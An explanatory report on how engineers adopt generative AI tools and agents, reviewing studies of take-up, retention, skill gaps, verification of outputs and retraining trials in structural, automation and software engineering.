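# Skill gaps and retraining of engineers who work with generative AI, and their effect on scaling AI-augmented workflows

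## Domain engineers, generative tools and the steps from access to output

Most engineers are domain engineers, meaning they trained in a field such as structures, machines, circuits, control or software rather than in machine learning. Many of them now have generative tools at work, which produce text, code, drawings or designs on request. These tools are built on a large language model (a program fitted to vast quantities of text so that it can continue any text plausibly) or a similar model. Engineers who qualified before about 2022 trained without them. Firms hope to close the resulting skill gap by retraining, so that engineers finish more work with the tools whose licences the firms pay for.

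What an engineer gets from a generative tool depends mostly on two abilities, interaction skill and domain expertise. Interaction skill, which some papers call AI Interaction Competence, is the ability to state a task to the tool, supply the context it needs, check the result and correct it. Domain expertise is knowledge of the engineering field, which lets a person judge whether a result is right. An engineer who has designed bridges for thirty years may have a great deal of domain expertise and almost no interaction skill. Engineers need both for verification, which means checking a tool's output by test, calculation, simulation or review before anyone uses it. An AI-augmented workflow is a sequence of engineering tasks in which generative tools do some steps and people do or check the others.

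### What engineers ask the tools to do

To find the forces in a building frame, a structural engineer first needs a model of it in analysis software such as SAP2000. Engineers mostly build the model by hand through menus, entering the coordinates of every joint, every beam and column, the supports, the material properties and the loads. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds the model from a written description instead. The engineer gives the gridlines of the floor plan, the number of storeys on each grid cell (0 for an open atrium), the storey heights and the loads, and gets back a script that SAP2000 can import. The system attempted ten irregular frames ten times each, and 90% of the scripts gave results within 1% of a hand-built model at the points compared.

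In the other 10%, some runs assigned beam properties to columns and others left out a load at one location. A model with faults like these can have the right geometry on screen, so the engineer still has to open the load display and section assignments and compare them with the brief.

General-purpose models did far worse on the same descriptions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no correct models, and only 4% of GPT-5.4's scripts imported, because SAP2000 accepts only exact table names. One GPT-5.4 run stretched a three-bay atrium across all five bays. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since the purpose-built system had SAP2000's syntax in its instructions and split the job into small pieces with automatic checks between them, while the general models had to write the whole script in one go. Still, the results fairly represent what an engineer would have got that spring by pasting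 a frame description into a general model and asking for a script.

Automation engineers program the controllers that run pumps, valves and conveyors. Much of their work starts from a control narrative, a document in which the customer describes in prose how the plant should behave. Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Spec2Control*, give the example of a fertiliser reactor where acid may flow only while the reactor's level is above 20% and below 90% of capacity. The engineer picks ready-made software blocks for the level sensor and the acid flow controller, then connects them in a diagram so that a high or low alarm stops the flow. One section of a narrative takes one to two hours, plus extensive testing. The researchers built Spec2Control at the automation company ABB, using the model GPT-5, to draft the diagram from the prose under an engineer's supervision. It got 98.6% of the control-strategy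 connections right across 65 test cases.

The fertiliser example has 32 connections. If this low error rate held for every connection and errors were independent, a little over a third of diagrams that size would contain at least one wrong connection. Errors probably cluster, so the true share may be lower, but someone still has to check the diagrams.

In software engineering, a common unit of work is the issue, a report of a fault or a request for a feature in an existing program. A developer describes the issue to a tool such as Claude Code or Codex, which edits the files and runs the tests. The developer then reads the change and proposes it to colleagues. If they accept it after review, it becomes a merged pull request. Researchers use the number of merged pull requests as a rough measure of software output. The developer may do something else while the tool runs. Becker, Rush and colleagues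 (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, found that some developers run several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

### Chat windows, built-in assistants and agents

A chat assistant runs in its own window and works from what the user types or pastes, so the user's main burden is supplying context. If an engineer forgets to mention that a beam sits outdoors, the answer won't account for it. The engineer then has to transfer the answer to the drawing or code by hand. Siemens argued in April 2026 that this transfer introduces errors and often takes as long as doing the work from scratch, though Siemens sells the alternative and may overstate how often this happens.

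An assistant built into engineering software can work from the project file. Autodesk (2026) released a preview of one inside Revit, its program for designing buildings, and suggests questions such as "How many structural columns have their Base Level set to L2?" The user doesn't have to describe the building, but does have to know the program's vocabulary and which jobs the assistant covers, since the preview supports only a limited set. Even a correct answer to the column question may not be the count the user needs, because it leaves out any column that starts on level 1 and runs up past level 2. Noticing the omission requires knowing how designers model columns.

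An agent is a generative tool that carries out many steps itself, such as editing files and running tests, and reports back. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, distinguish a system that gives a single response from one that works in a loop, breaking an objective into subtasks, calling other software, evaluating intermediate results and adapting its next actions. Siemens's Eigen Engineering Agent works this way inside TIA Portal, the company's software for programming factory controllers. It writes control code, checks it against the project's requirements and repeats until the work is ready for review. By June 2026 Siemens had added a function that turns a plain-language description of a machine into a complete project.

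An engineer working with an agent makes fewer small decisions and two large ones: exactly what to ask for and whether to accept a large piece of finished work. The agent's own checks only partly help, because if the request was ambiguous, the agent can misread it the same way in both the code and the check.

Real products mix these types. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) built an assistant for programming industrial controllers that works at four levels. It gives advice in text, writes code on request, compiles the code when the engineer triggers it, and loads it onto the machine only after the engineer explicitly confirms. The engineer first supplies the list of input and output signals, the device labels, the hardware layout and the existing programs. This was not enough for the test machine, which sorts coloured metal discs. The researchers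 also had to explain where the disc magazines stood, which sensor reading meant that a magazine was loaded and which way the belt moved. No file contained those facts, because people who work on a machine every day seldom think to write them down. Successful compilation also does not show that the machine will sort correctly. Kersting and Benndorf say that this takes tests on the hardware or an expert's review.

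### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Language models sometimes produce confident, well-written falsehoods, called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. It learns spelling and sentence structure easily because their patterns recur constantly, but an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong at this stage. Later training could push the model towards answering "I don't know". However, most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess never scores worse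 than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues did not study engineering, but the exact name of a table in SAP2000's file format, or a seldom-cited clause in a building code, looks more like a birthday than like spelling. Engineers cannot spot a wrong value by the quality of the writing, because the prose around it reads as smoothly as the prose around a right one.

### From access to delivered work

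A firm that buys a tool for its engineers gets extra output only after several things have happened in a row. The engineers need access, meaning a licence and permission to use the tool on real project data. Some then try it (take-up, an engineer's first use of an available tool), and some of those continue to use it regularly (retention). Each continuing user gains something, after subtracting the time spent writing requests, checking and correcting. And some share of that gain survives review, testing, approvals and handovers to reach work that the firm delivers. The steps multiply:

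$$\text{firm gain} = \text{access} \times \text{take-up} \times \text{retention} \times \text{gain per user} \times \text{share delivered}$$

Take an invented firm of 100 engineers. Every number here is an illustration, chosen for easy arithmetic and not drawn from any study.

| Step | Invented value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 90 of 100 engineers | 90 engineers |
| Take-up | 60% of those try the tool | 54 engineers |
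| Retention | half of those keep using it | 27 engineers |
| Gain per continuing user | 20% more output | the output of 5.4 extra engineers |
| Share delivered | half | the output of 2.7 extra engineers |

Nine in ten engineers at the firm have the tool, and every regular user is 20% more productive, but the firm delivers just 2.7% more work. A manager who hears only the 20% figure will expect a much larger gain.

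Licences for the last ten engineers would raise the result from 2.7% to 3.0%. Keeping everyone who tried the tool would double it to 5.4%, and so would training that raised the gain per user from 20% to 40%, or a delivery process that let the whole gain through. The delivery process is easy to overlook because individual engineers don't control it. It appears to matter in software, where, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI tools write much more code without a matching increase in new software released.

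Multiplying five numbers simplifies what happens in real firms. Engineers who expect to benefit from a tool are more likely to keep using it, so pressing the other 27 engineers who tried it to continue would probably add less than the formula suggests. The 20% also has to apply to the whole job. If a tool halves the time for tasks that fill a quarter of the week, the engineer saves an eighth of the week, which allows about 14% more output rather than the 100% that a test of those tasks alone would show. A wrong design that gets past review can also cost more than many quickly produced designs earned.

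Raising any of these numbers takes what economists call complementary investment, which is spending on training, data or reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays off. Firms are wary of paying for general training, the economic term for training whose value workers can take to another employer.

### Where the evidence comes from

The best measurements come from software engineering, largely because the work leaves records. Telemetry, the automatic logging of tool use and code changes, covers large numbers of developers without surveys. Programming tasks are also small and numerous enough for randomized trials, which assign people or tasks to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute differences to the condition. The evaluation organisation METR asked 57 experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, randomly allowed or barred AI use for each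 one, and compared the times over more than 800 tasks.

Physical engineering (mechanical, civil, electrical, chemical and automation engineering) has little evidence of this kind. A bridge design takes months, and no two are alike. Most of what is known about how these engineers use generative tools comes from surveys and interviews, and the surveys often cover other groups. Cunha and colleagues, writing for mechanical engineers, take their adoption figures from a McKinsey survey of organisations in general. Technical papers such as those on SAP2000 and Spec2Control test the tool on prepared problems, which is useful, but results could be quite different in a design office where engineers have mixed skills and briefs are half-complete. Siemens, a vendor, says its agent works at two to five times the speed of manual work, but its press release does not explain how the company measured this.

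The most direct evidence on retraining comes from trials of training, but these mostly tested people in other professions. Their results may not apply to engineers, since a course that helps someone write a better memo may not help them catch a missing load.

Even the general literature on AI and productivity leans towards work unlike engineering. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments across occupations and found that over 70% used simple, well-defined tasks. They count a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four dimensions: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, its dependence on other tasks and the context it needs. Much engineering design would score high on all four. Gains were also smaller in the field (15–30%) than in controlled trials (20–60%), as one would expect if some of the gain is lost in moving from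 a well-defined task to a working organisation.

### Why results from early 2025 do not describe the tools of late 2026

METR's first trial found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. That finding still stands for those tools. When METR repeated the trial from August 2025, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the repeat probably understates the gain, because many developers declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

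The models have kept changing since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which participants worked on speeding up a script with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. Everyone in the pilot had AI, so the difference is between the two models. The pilot covered only one programming task, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress across public models more broadly, and add that the progress is getting harder to measure.

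The problem comes from changes in how developers work as well as from better models. A developer who hands an issue to an agent and turns to something else may need different skills from one who waits for suggestions. Training designed around the older way of working could teach habits that no longer help. It is also hard to measure what AI adds, because the comparison group is disappearing as people refuse to work without it.

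Findings about people may stay valid longer than findings about tools. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR suggests this may be because its staff had in mind earlier findings that developers misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

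## Which engineers take up the tools and which keep using them

The most neutral figures on take-up come from a quarterly US survey that asks workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, report that the share of architecture and engineering workers who said yes rose from 29.8% in the third quarter of 2024 to 63.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Among computer and mathematical workers, the group that includes software developers, it rose from 54.3% to 71.9%. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed from 24.5 to 8.8 percentage points.

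Figures for single quarters are unreliable. The engineering share fell by nine points at the start of 2025 and rose by fifteen a year later. Each survey wave covers only about 3,500 workers across all occupations, and architects and engineers make up roughly 2% of the US workforce, so one quarter's figure probably comes from fewer than a hundred of them. The rise is real, but 63.1% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

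Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, pool four waves from August 2025 to May 2026 to get steadier numbers. They find that 78.8% of software developers used generative AI at work, among the highest shares of any occupation. Shares for individual tasks were lower, and no task in the economy passed 70%. Of the workers whose jobs involve settling design specifications with others, 54.8% used AI for that task, while none of those who inspect electrical systems for defects used it for the inspections. In most occupations, some people use the tools while others doing nearly the same work do not, so the kind of work explains only part of who takes them up.

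### Why surveys give anything from 27% to 88%

Survey results for architecture, engineering and construction (AEC) vary much more, and most of the organisations behind them have something to sell. Bluebeam (2025) makes software for the building trades. UpCodes, which published *The State of AI in AEC* (2026), sells an AI assistant for looking up building codes and recruited some of its respondents from its own users. *The Present & Future of Work in Engineering & Architecture* (Fasano, 2026) is a report for the Engineering Management Institute, which sells staff development programmes to engineering firms. Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026) follows its findings about unreliable AI with a list of the company's own calculators.

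Xiong, Netser and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Socio-technical assessment of generative AI integration in architecture, engineering, and construction (AEC)*, are mostly university researchers with nothing to sell. But they recruited participants through professional associations, LinkedIn, webinars and conferences, which favour people already interested in the subject. For *The Promise and Peril of AI*, the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) polled its readers less than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

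| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMechE | 2024 | 125 engineers | employer has introduced AI or related tools | 41.9% |
| Xiong and colleagues | May–November 2024 | 162 AEC professionals in 13 occupations | uses generative tools at least weekly | 67% |
| Bluebeam | July 2024 | over 400 technology decision-makers, 8 countries | firm uses AI in at least one project phase | 74% |
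| Bluebeam | July 2025 | over 1,000 technology decision-makers, 5 countries | firm uses AI for automation, problem-solving or decision-making | 27% |
| Fasano | published 2026 | over 300 or over 400 engineers and architects (the summary gives both) | uses AI tools at work | 88% |
| UpCodes | published 2026 | 889 AEC professionals | uses AI at least monthly | 81% |
| Omni Calculator | 2026 | 402 US engineers and students | uses AI tools in daily work or studies | 86% |

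Survey wording alone can greatly change how many firms report using AI. The building trades did not abandon AI between Bluebeam's 2024 and 2025 surveys, but the question changed. In 2024, a firm counted as a user if it used AI in any phase of a project, according to Building Design+Construction's *Nearly three-quarters of AEC companies are using artificial intelligence* (2024). The 2025 wording covers automation, problem-solving and decision-making, and a manager whose staff use ChatGPT to tidy up emails might well say no. The mix of countries surveyed also changed.

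Frequency of use matters about as much. Fasano's 88% falls to 21% if only daily users are counted. The Royal Academy of Engineering (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Institution of Engineering and Technology, another British professional body, in which 58% of engineering employers used AI in some form and 18% used it regularly.

A firm can count as an AI user even if none of its engineers use the tools. About three-quarters of US AEC firms use AI, but mostly in business development and marketing, according to Building Design+Construction's *AEC report reveals firms are in the throes of AI transition*. That survey covered about 300 industry leaders and was sponsored by Unanet (2026), which sells business software to such firms. In the IMechE poll, 57.7% of the organisations that had introduced AI had introduced it in their engineering teams, or about a quarter of all the organisations polled.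 ASCE (the American Society of Civil Engineers) pointed out that nobody can separate the engineers' answers from the others in Bluebeam's survey, because the respondents were anonymous.

Recruitment probably explains the high figures for 2024. About 93% of respondents to Xiong and colleagues' survey used generative tools at least occasionally, while the US survey found that 30% to 36% of architecture and engineering workers used them for work in roughly the same months. The questions differ a little, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to answer.

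Still, Xiong and colleagues give the most detailed picture of where these professionals think the tools fit. Respondents rated how well generative AI suits each standard task in their occupation, and the researchers averaged the ratings on a scale from −1 to +1. Compliance managers had the highest average, at 0.22, followed by drafters at 0.16. Building inspectors scored −0.31 and construction labourers −0.89. Among types of activity, processing information scored 0.26 and physical work −1.00. Even the highest scores are only a little above zero, so in 2024 the respondents, most of whom already used the tools, thought them a middling fit for their own jobs. The ratings are opinions rather than test results, and they predate the assistants that Autodesk and Siemens have since built into engineering software.

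Fasano draws a stronger conclusion from the 2026 survey, that frequency of use is what matters. More than one in four daily users reported "transformational" productivity gains, while none of the less frequent users did. Given the sample size, about twenty people reported such gains. The causation could also run the other way, since engineers who find that a tool saves them hours will naturally use it every day.

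### Use that employers do not see

Managers may undercount AI use because staff do some of it without their knowledge. *Engineers are Optimistic, but AI Skills Gaps Continue*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports a survey of nearly 5,400 professionals by the Specialist Staffing Group, a recruitment firm for scientists and engineers. More than half of the science and engineering professionals said they used unauthorised AI tools every week. Improving staff AI skills was the main challenge for their organisation according to 32% of the US professionals and 23% of engineers worldwide. Those two figures deserve some caution, because a staffing firm gains from talk of skill shortages. The figure for unauthorised use is harder to dismiss, because people have little reason to admit to something they don't do.

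In Britain, where the group is called SThree, half of technology workers used unapproved tools weekly, according to IT Brief UK's *Half of UK tech staff turning to risky 'shadow AI'* (2025). TechRound adds that 81% said they understood the dangers, 39% relied on the tools to speed up tasks and 17% would struggle to meet deadlines without them. Unauthorised use may not always break a clear rule, since half of Xiong and colleagues' respondents worked in organisations with no policy on generative AI, where an engineer might reasonably be unsure whether a tool was allowed.

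This may partly explain why, in July 2025, Bluebeam's managers reported 27% while 47% of US architecture and engineering workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs.

### Who tried a command-line agent at Microsoft

Logs of tool use avoid the problems of self-report. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), three Microsoft researchers followed the company's software engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026, as Microsoft offered them agents that run from the command line, the text window where developers type instructions. Their analysis of take-up covers one of these agents, Copilot CLI, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub.

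The researchers started with every employee who had a software engineer's job title. They dropped two large divisions whose members could use another agent, Claude Code, and anyone elsewhere who held or had once held a Claude Code licence, because choosing whether to add a second agent is different from choosing whether to adopt a first. They also dropped engineers who had tried Copilot CLI before 5 January. Everyone left could use Copilot CLI but had not yet done so. Studies that look for traces of AI in public code lack such a list, so they cannot be used to distinguish developers who avoid AI from those whose use leaves no trace. The engineers had also had the older versions of Copilot, which work inside the code editor, for several years, so these results describe the arrival of a new kind of tool at a company already very familiar with AI.

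The model of first use goes week by week. An engineer who first opened Copilot CLI in the fifth week contributes five records, four marked no and one marked yes, and then leaves the data. The researchers estimate the chance of a yes with a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p_{iw}}{1-p_{iw}}=a_w+d_i+b\cdot x_i+c\cdot s_{iw}$$

Here $p_{iw}$ is the chance that engineer $i$, who has not used the tool before, first uses it in week $w$. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of first use, $p_{iw}/(1-p_{iw})$. The term $a_w$ accounts for anything that affected the whole company that week, such as a holiday, and $d_i$ accounts for differences between broad divisions. The term $x_i$ contains the engineer's grade, years at Microsoft, pull requests per week and days of Copilot use in the editor, all measured before the rollout. The term $s_{iw}$ measures how many of the engineer's colleagues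 had used Copilot CLI in the previous 14 days. The weights $b$ and $c$ measure how strongly the variables in $x_i$ and $s_{iw}$ are associated with first use.

An engineer counts as retained if they used Copilot CLI on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with their first use, or about half the working days in that period. The researchers left out anyone who started too late to have 14 days on record, and checked that the model also fitted with thresholds of 3 and 7 days. Because the window is short, someone who used the agent daily for two weeks and then gave it up would still count as retained.

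| Compared engineers | Odds of first use | Odds of retention |
|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of colleagues under the same second-level manager use the tool, against none | +216% | +66% |
| A quarter or more of code-review partners use it, against none | +54% | a similar rise |
| Direct manager uses it, against does not | +82% | +22% |
| 60 or more days of Copilot in the editor over 13 weeks, against none | +83% | 12–15% lower |
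| Two or more pull requests a week, against none | +34% | +31% |
| The two most junior grades, against mid-level | −13% and −14% | noisy |
| Senior grade just above mid-level, against mid-level | +22% | about the same |
| Under one year at Microsoft, against 5–15 years | +11% | about the same |

A percentage change in odds is larger than the corresponding percentage change in probability. If an engineer with no colleagues using the tool had a 5% chance of trying it in a given week (an invented figure), odds 216% higher would raise that chance to about 14%.

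Engineers who had used Copilot in the editor were more likely to try the command-line agent, Copilot CLI, but less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that this is because they had a familiar tool to go back to, which seems right. An engineer who stops using Copilot CLI after three days may still use AI in the editor all day, so a firm that counts active users of a single product can easily mistake switching tools for giving up on AI.

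### Influence or resemblance

The figure for colleagues is the largest in the table, and Murphy-Hill et al. advise firms to make tool use visible so that it spreads. But they admit they cannot separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to cluster together.

A command-line agent suits a team that maintains build scripts at the command line far better than a team in the same division that lays out screens in a visual editor. Members of the first team might each discover the tool on their own over a few weeks, but everyone after the first would still have colleagues who already used it, and the model would attribute their adoption to those colleagues. Looking back 14 days doesn't solve this, because people who respond separately to the same circumstances rarely do so on the same day. The week term removes only shocks that hit everyone, and the division term removes only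 lasting differences between divisions, so neither accounts for a team that starts a new project well suited to the agent.

An engineer whose manager uses the tool may be using it because they were told to, which is a different kind of influence from watching a colleague get good results.

A firm could test the peer effect by giving the tool early to randomly chosen engineers and checking whether their colleagues adopted it faster than other engineers' colleagues did. Without such a trial, it is safest to assume that the effect is real but smaller than the table implies. Demonstrations by colleagues take little effort and are worth trying, especially since the researchers estimate that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests. The researchers say they work for a company that sells these tools and encourages its staff to use them, so social pressure to try an agent was probably stronger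 there than at most employers.

### Whether older and senior engineers resist

In the Microsoft data, senior engineers without management duties were more likely than mid-level ones to try the agent, and junior engineers were less likely. Managers did not differ from mid-level engineers, and years at the company hardly mattered, apart from slightly higher uptake among the newest hires. ASCE (2025) asked civil engineers what made older members of the profession warier of AI, which assumes that they are. The Microsoft data don't support that assumption for software engineers, but job level and tenure are not the same as age, since a person can join a company at fifty-five or stay at mid-level for thirty years.

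Harvard Business Review's *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) describes research on 28,698 software engineers at a large technology company. A year after the company introduced a coding assistant, 41% of them had tried it. The share was 39% among engineers aged 40 and over, two points below the average, and 31% among women, ten points below. According to Çıtak's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), the company had installed the assistant on every work device and promoted it throughout 2024, so access was not the obstacle.

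Older engineers may also risk more by being seen to use AI. The same researchers showed 1,026 engineers identical code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those reviewers rated the author 9% less competent, and *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) reports that the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who did not use AI themselves, according to *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026). That paper's own experiment found no penalty for disclosing AI use in a setting where it was normal. The stigma may therefore fade as more people use the tools, but in 2024 an older engineer could sensibly have avoided them to protect their reputation.

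MIT Sloan describes earlier trials of GitHub Copilot at three companies, where less-experienced developers adopted the tool at higher rates. Copilot completed code as the developer typed, which helps most when the developer doesn't know what comes next. With an agent, the developer mostly specifies tasks and judges results, and experience helps with both.

Comments from Microsoft developers fit this explanation. Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed people two weeks after they attended an internal "Agentic Engineering Day" of demonstrations and tutorials, and received 609 responses to open questions. One developer thought the tools especially suited senior people, who can break work into small pieces and review the results, and was less convinced about juniors. A principal-level developer described assignments that took 5 to 10 clarifying prompts, with 10 to 15 minutes for each round. The developer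 filled the waits with meetings and design reviews, which junior engineers have fewer of. The survey can't show how common these views were, because the respondents had chosen to attend an event about agents and one researcher picked the themes and quotations.

Some experienced engineers are sceptical of the tools, often about how well they work. In *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), 78% of developers with under five years' experience thought giving specific instructions in a prompt was effective, compared with 39% of those with more than fifteen. One developer in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), an interview study, said that seniors adopt AI more slowly and that juniors miss the edge cases, where AI does worst.

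One of ASCE's respondents, the retired professor William McAnally, described using AI selectively. He had tested language models on technical subjects he knew well and caught them making things up. A newcomer to those subjects would have caught fewer fabrications and might have been more impressed. The caution that ASCE presents as generational may partly reflect domain expertise.

It is still unclear how career stage affects physical engineers' use of AI. UpCodes found that mid-career professionals used AI more often than people at either end of their careers, and were more comfortable with it than late-career colleagues, but many of the respondents were UpCodes customers. In *Generative AI and the Future Engineering Workforce* (Long, Lim and Warren, 2026), several of the nineteen civil engineering employers and alumni interviewed said they relied on new graduates to show them what the tools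 could do. This suggests that new graduates are more familiar with the tools, but not necessarily that experienced engineers resist them, since many of the same interviewees said they wanted to learn.

### Why engineers hold back

Bick and colleagues model the decision to use a tool in a way that helps to sort the reasons people give. Worker $i$ uses generative AI for task $t$ if the gain is larger than the cost:

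$$g_t>\mu_t+\xi_i+\epsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $g_t$ is the productivity gain on the task, $\mu_t$ is a barrier shared by everyone doing the task, $\xi_i$ is a barrier that a worker faces on every task, and $\epsilon_{i,t}$ covers everything else. Rules about client data are part of $\mu_t$, and not knowing how to use the tool is part of $\xi_i$. Retraining can lower $\xi_i$ but does little about $\mu_t$.

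**Liability for errors.** A licensed engineer who signs off a design is responsible for it. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, says this holds however the firm used AI, and ASCE policy (2024) is that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. A sponsored report carried by AAP makes a related point about product engineers, whose decisions become fixed once the product ships. Engineers are also responsible for their junior colleagues' drawings, yet they still delegate to those colleagues. The difference is probably that an engineer knows which mistakes a particular colleague tends to make and can check for those. A generative tool's errors are less predictable, so more of its output needs checking.

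Omni Calculator found that 89% of its respondents trusted AI results only after checking them, 71% thought AI saved time and only 9% thought it improved accuracy. Among UpCodes' respondents, doubt about accuracy was the most common barrier, at 45%. Liability would also explain why engineers began with low-risk work. In the 2024 IMechE poll, the most common personal use was writing memos, emails and pitches (32.4%), although more respondents wanted help with data analysis (57.1%) and simulation (45.7%) in future.

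**Missing project context.** Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Context Collapse*, interviewed 15 professionals who often used generative tools, including a physician, an accountant and an animator but no engineers. Tool developers try to supply context by collecting documents, files and past conversations. The interviewees still had to do extra work to get usable results, because much of the relevant context lay in their relationships with clients and the purpose of each project. Michele Heyward, one of ASCE's respondents, made the same complaint about construction sites, where people solve problems in conversation and write them down afterwards. In Bluebeam's 2025 survey, 52% of respondents still used paper in design and 43% relied on physical signatures, and a tool can't use a decision recorded only in pencil on a drawing.

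Security of shared data was the most common obstacle in Bluebeam's survey (42%), and 69% said that worries about future regulation had affected their AI plans. Privacy was the second most common barrier UpCodes reported, at 39%. Sharing data is difficult for consulting engineers because the drawings often belong to a client. The staffing survey suggests that rules meant to protect data mostly push engineers onto unapproved tools, where the client's data is less safe. A firm that bans a public chat assistant without providing an approved one may end up with worse security and not know how many of its engineers use AI.

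There is little direct evidence that poor fit with engineering software discourages engineers from using generative AI. The tools that Xiong and colleagues' respondents used most in 2024 were ChatGPT, the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E, and GitHub Copilot, none of which was made for structural or mechanical design. In the IMechE poll, 58.4% of adopting organisations used language models and 19.5% used generative design, which optimises a part's shape through simulation. UpCodes claims that professionals were waiting for tools that fit their workflows, but it sells such a tool and so has an interest in that conclusion. As more vendors build assistants into engineering programs, poor fit should fade as an obstacle sooner than liability does.

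Some engineers who report a lack of expertise may lack the time to learn. Lack of technical expertise was the most common barrier in Xiong and colleagues' survey (26.0%), ahead of uncertain financial return (16.8%), and 38% of UpCodes' respondents named a lack of knowledge or training. Xiong and colleagues' list of six barriers did not include time, so a respondent with no spare hours would probably have chosen expertise. Long and colleagues' interviewees had mostly taught themselves, and their firms often expected quick productivity gains before offering much support. An engineer facing a deadline will use the familiar method, even if an afternoon of practice would within a month save more time than it took.

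Bick and colleagues found signs that the effort of learning to use generative AI comes mainly at the start. People with more experience of it used it for more of their tasks, and workers whose jobs included a task where AI use was common were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Learning the tool on a task where it clearly helps seems to make it easier to use on the next one. A structural engineer might start by summarising a long specification, where mistakes are easy to catch, well before using the tool for frame analysis.

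## The skills that turn tool use into good engineering work

Engineers who keep using a generative tool can gain a great deal from it or almost nothing. Knowledge of machine learning, interaction skill and domain expertise could explain the difference. Suppose a structural engineer asks a tool for a frame model. Knowing some machine learning would help the engineer understand why the tool made up a table name that SAP2000 rejects. With interaction skill, the engineer would state the storey heights and loads at the start and ask for the total load as a check. With domain expertise, the engineer would see that the total is too low because it omits the snow load.

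A firm that plans to retrain its engineers needs to know which skills they lack. A course on neural networks takes far longer than a workshop on writing prompts, and neither teaches engineering knowledge such as how to calculate snow loads.

### A trial of self-study with a chatbot

For *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates. The students first took a 15-question exam on machine learning and language models. Those who answered eight or more questions correctly counted as advanced, and the rest as novices. They then had three days to learn as much as they could about large language models, spending at least three hours a day.

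The researchers then randomly assigned each student to one of two groups. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use anything except language models, such as textbooks, videos or friends. Afterwards, the remaining students took a 28-question exam with one page of notes. Fully correct answers earned one point, and partly correct answers earned half a point. Each student got $50, and the top tenth got another $150.

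Students with ChatGPT scored 56% of the available points on average, and the others scored 48%. The difference is about two questions out of 28, or a third of a standard deviation. It remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the first exam, grades, gender and study preferences.

To find out who gained most, Anand and Idan ran regressions of roughly this form:

$$Y_i=\alpha+\beta T_i+\gamma M_i+\delta\,(T_i\times M_i)+\text{controls}+\epsilon_i$$

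Here $Y_i$ is student $i$'s final score, $T_i$ is 1 for students with ChatGPT and 0 for the others, and $M_i$ is a student characteristic, such as grades. If $\delta$ is positive, students with more of that characteristic gained more from ChatGPT. $\delta$ was not distinguishable from zero for grades (p = 0.59) or the first exam (p = 0.2), but it was positive for interaction skill (p < 0.05). Novices with strong interaction skill gained the most, while those without it gained much less, even though they had plenty left to learn. Anand and Idan do not report the size of $\delta$, so the trial suggests that interaction skill matters but not how much.

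They also randomly divided the novices with ChatGPT into four arms.

| What novices had besides ChatGPT | Average final score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| A concept map: the main topics and a recommended order | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| A fourth hour of study each day | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Permission to study with other novices in the arm | no result given | no result given |

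Extra time had no effect. The concept map seems to have helped, but with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, the gain could easily be due to chance. If the researchers split the students evenly, each group had at most 22 people. The map appeared to help students with weak interaction skill the most, which makes sense because much of that skill is knowing what to ask next, and the map showed them.

The main weakness of the trial is how it measured interaction skill. Anand and Idan first list it among the items students rated themselves on in a survey, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour instead, without describing that behaviour. If it was a self-rating, the measure may partly reflect students' confidence or how often they already used chatbots.

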